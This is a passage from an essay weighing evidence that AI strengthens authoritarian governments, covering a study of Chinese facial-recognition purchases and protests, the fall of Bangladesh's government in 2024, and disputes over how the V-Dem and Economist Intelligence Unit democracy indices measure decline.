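The best evidence that AI strengthens authoritarian rulers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local governments' purchases of facial recognition with data on protests. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that unrest then declined.

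That decline might have happened anyway, since protests often die down by themselves. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police have already bought. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already acquired more facial recognition. The companies that won these contracts also developed more software afterward, for commercial customers as well as for the state. Rulers and suppliers both gained, which fits Feldstein's account better than any prediction of rule by engineers.

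This is stronger evidence than a count of countries that have bought cameras, but it comes from one country with a large and loyal police force. Even there, surveillance did not prevent protests against pandemic restrictions in many cities in November 2022. The police used phone data and cameras to trace some of the protesters, yet the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks.

In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government had bought surveillance equipment, but the government fell in August 2024 after the army declined to enforce a curfew against protesters. Cameras and phone records can identify protesters, but the government still needed people willing to shoot at them. Davidson and colleagues fear what would happen if machines could do the shooting, but the evidence so far comes from governments that still relied on people.

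### What democracy indices can show

Two well-known indices show democracy declining. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which scores countries from 0 to 10, put the world average at 5.17 for 2024, down from 5.52 in 2006. These results seem to support the 49% of respondents in the 2019 canvassing who expected technology to weaken democracy by 2030.

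But the decline began too early for recent AI to have started it. The title of V-Dem's 2025 report, *25 Years of Autocratization*, dates the start to about 2000, before Facebook existed. AI might have sped up the decline, as Agre's amplification model would predict. To show this, researchers would need to know how fast democracy would have declined without AI, and they have no similar group of countries that went without it. ChatGPT spread across most of the world within months, at the same time as high inflation, a war in Europe and the after-effects of a pandemic.

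The scores also depend on judgement. V-Dem asks several thousand experts to rate things such as press freedom, and experts who read alarming news about AI might become more pessimistic in general. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared such ratings with measures that require less judgement, such as how often rulers lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. Researchers at V-Dem replied that a ruler can damage democracy without affecting those measures, and that they had found no evidence of growing pessimism among their experts.

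An accurate index of democracy could still miss the change that many of the warnings described. V-Dem's main measure of electoral democracy covers elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. Those scores could all stay the same even if an AI company gained influence over legislators through legal donations, or began to decide which political arguments its chatbot would make.
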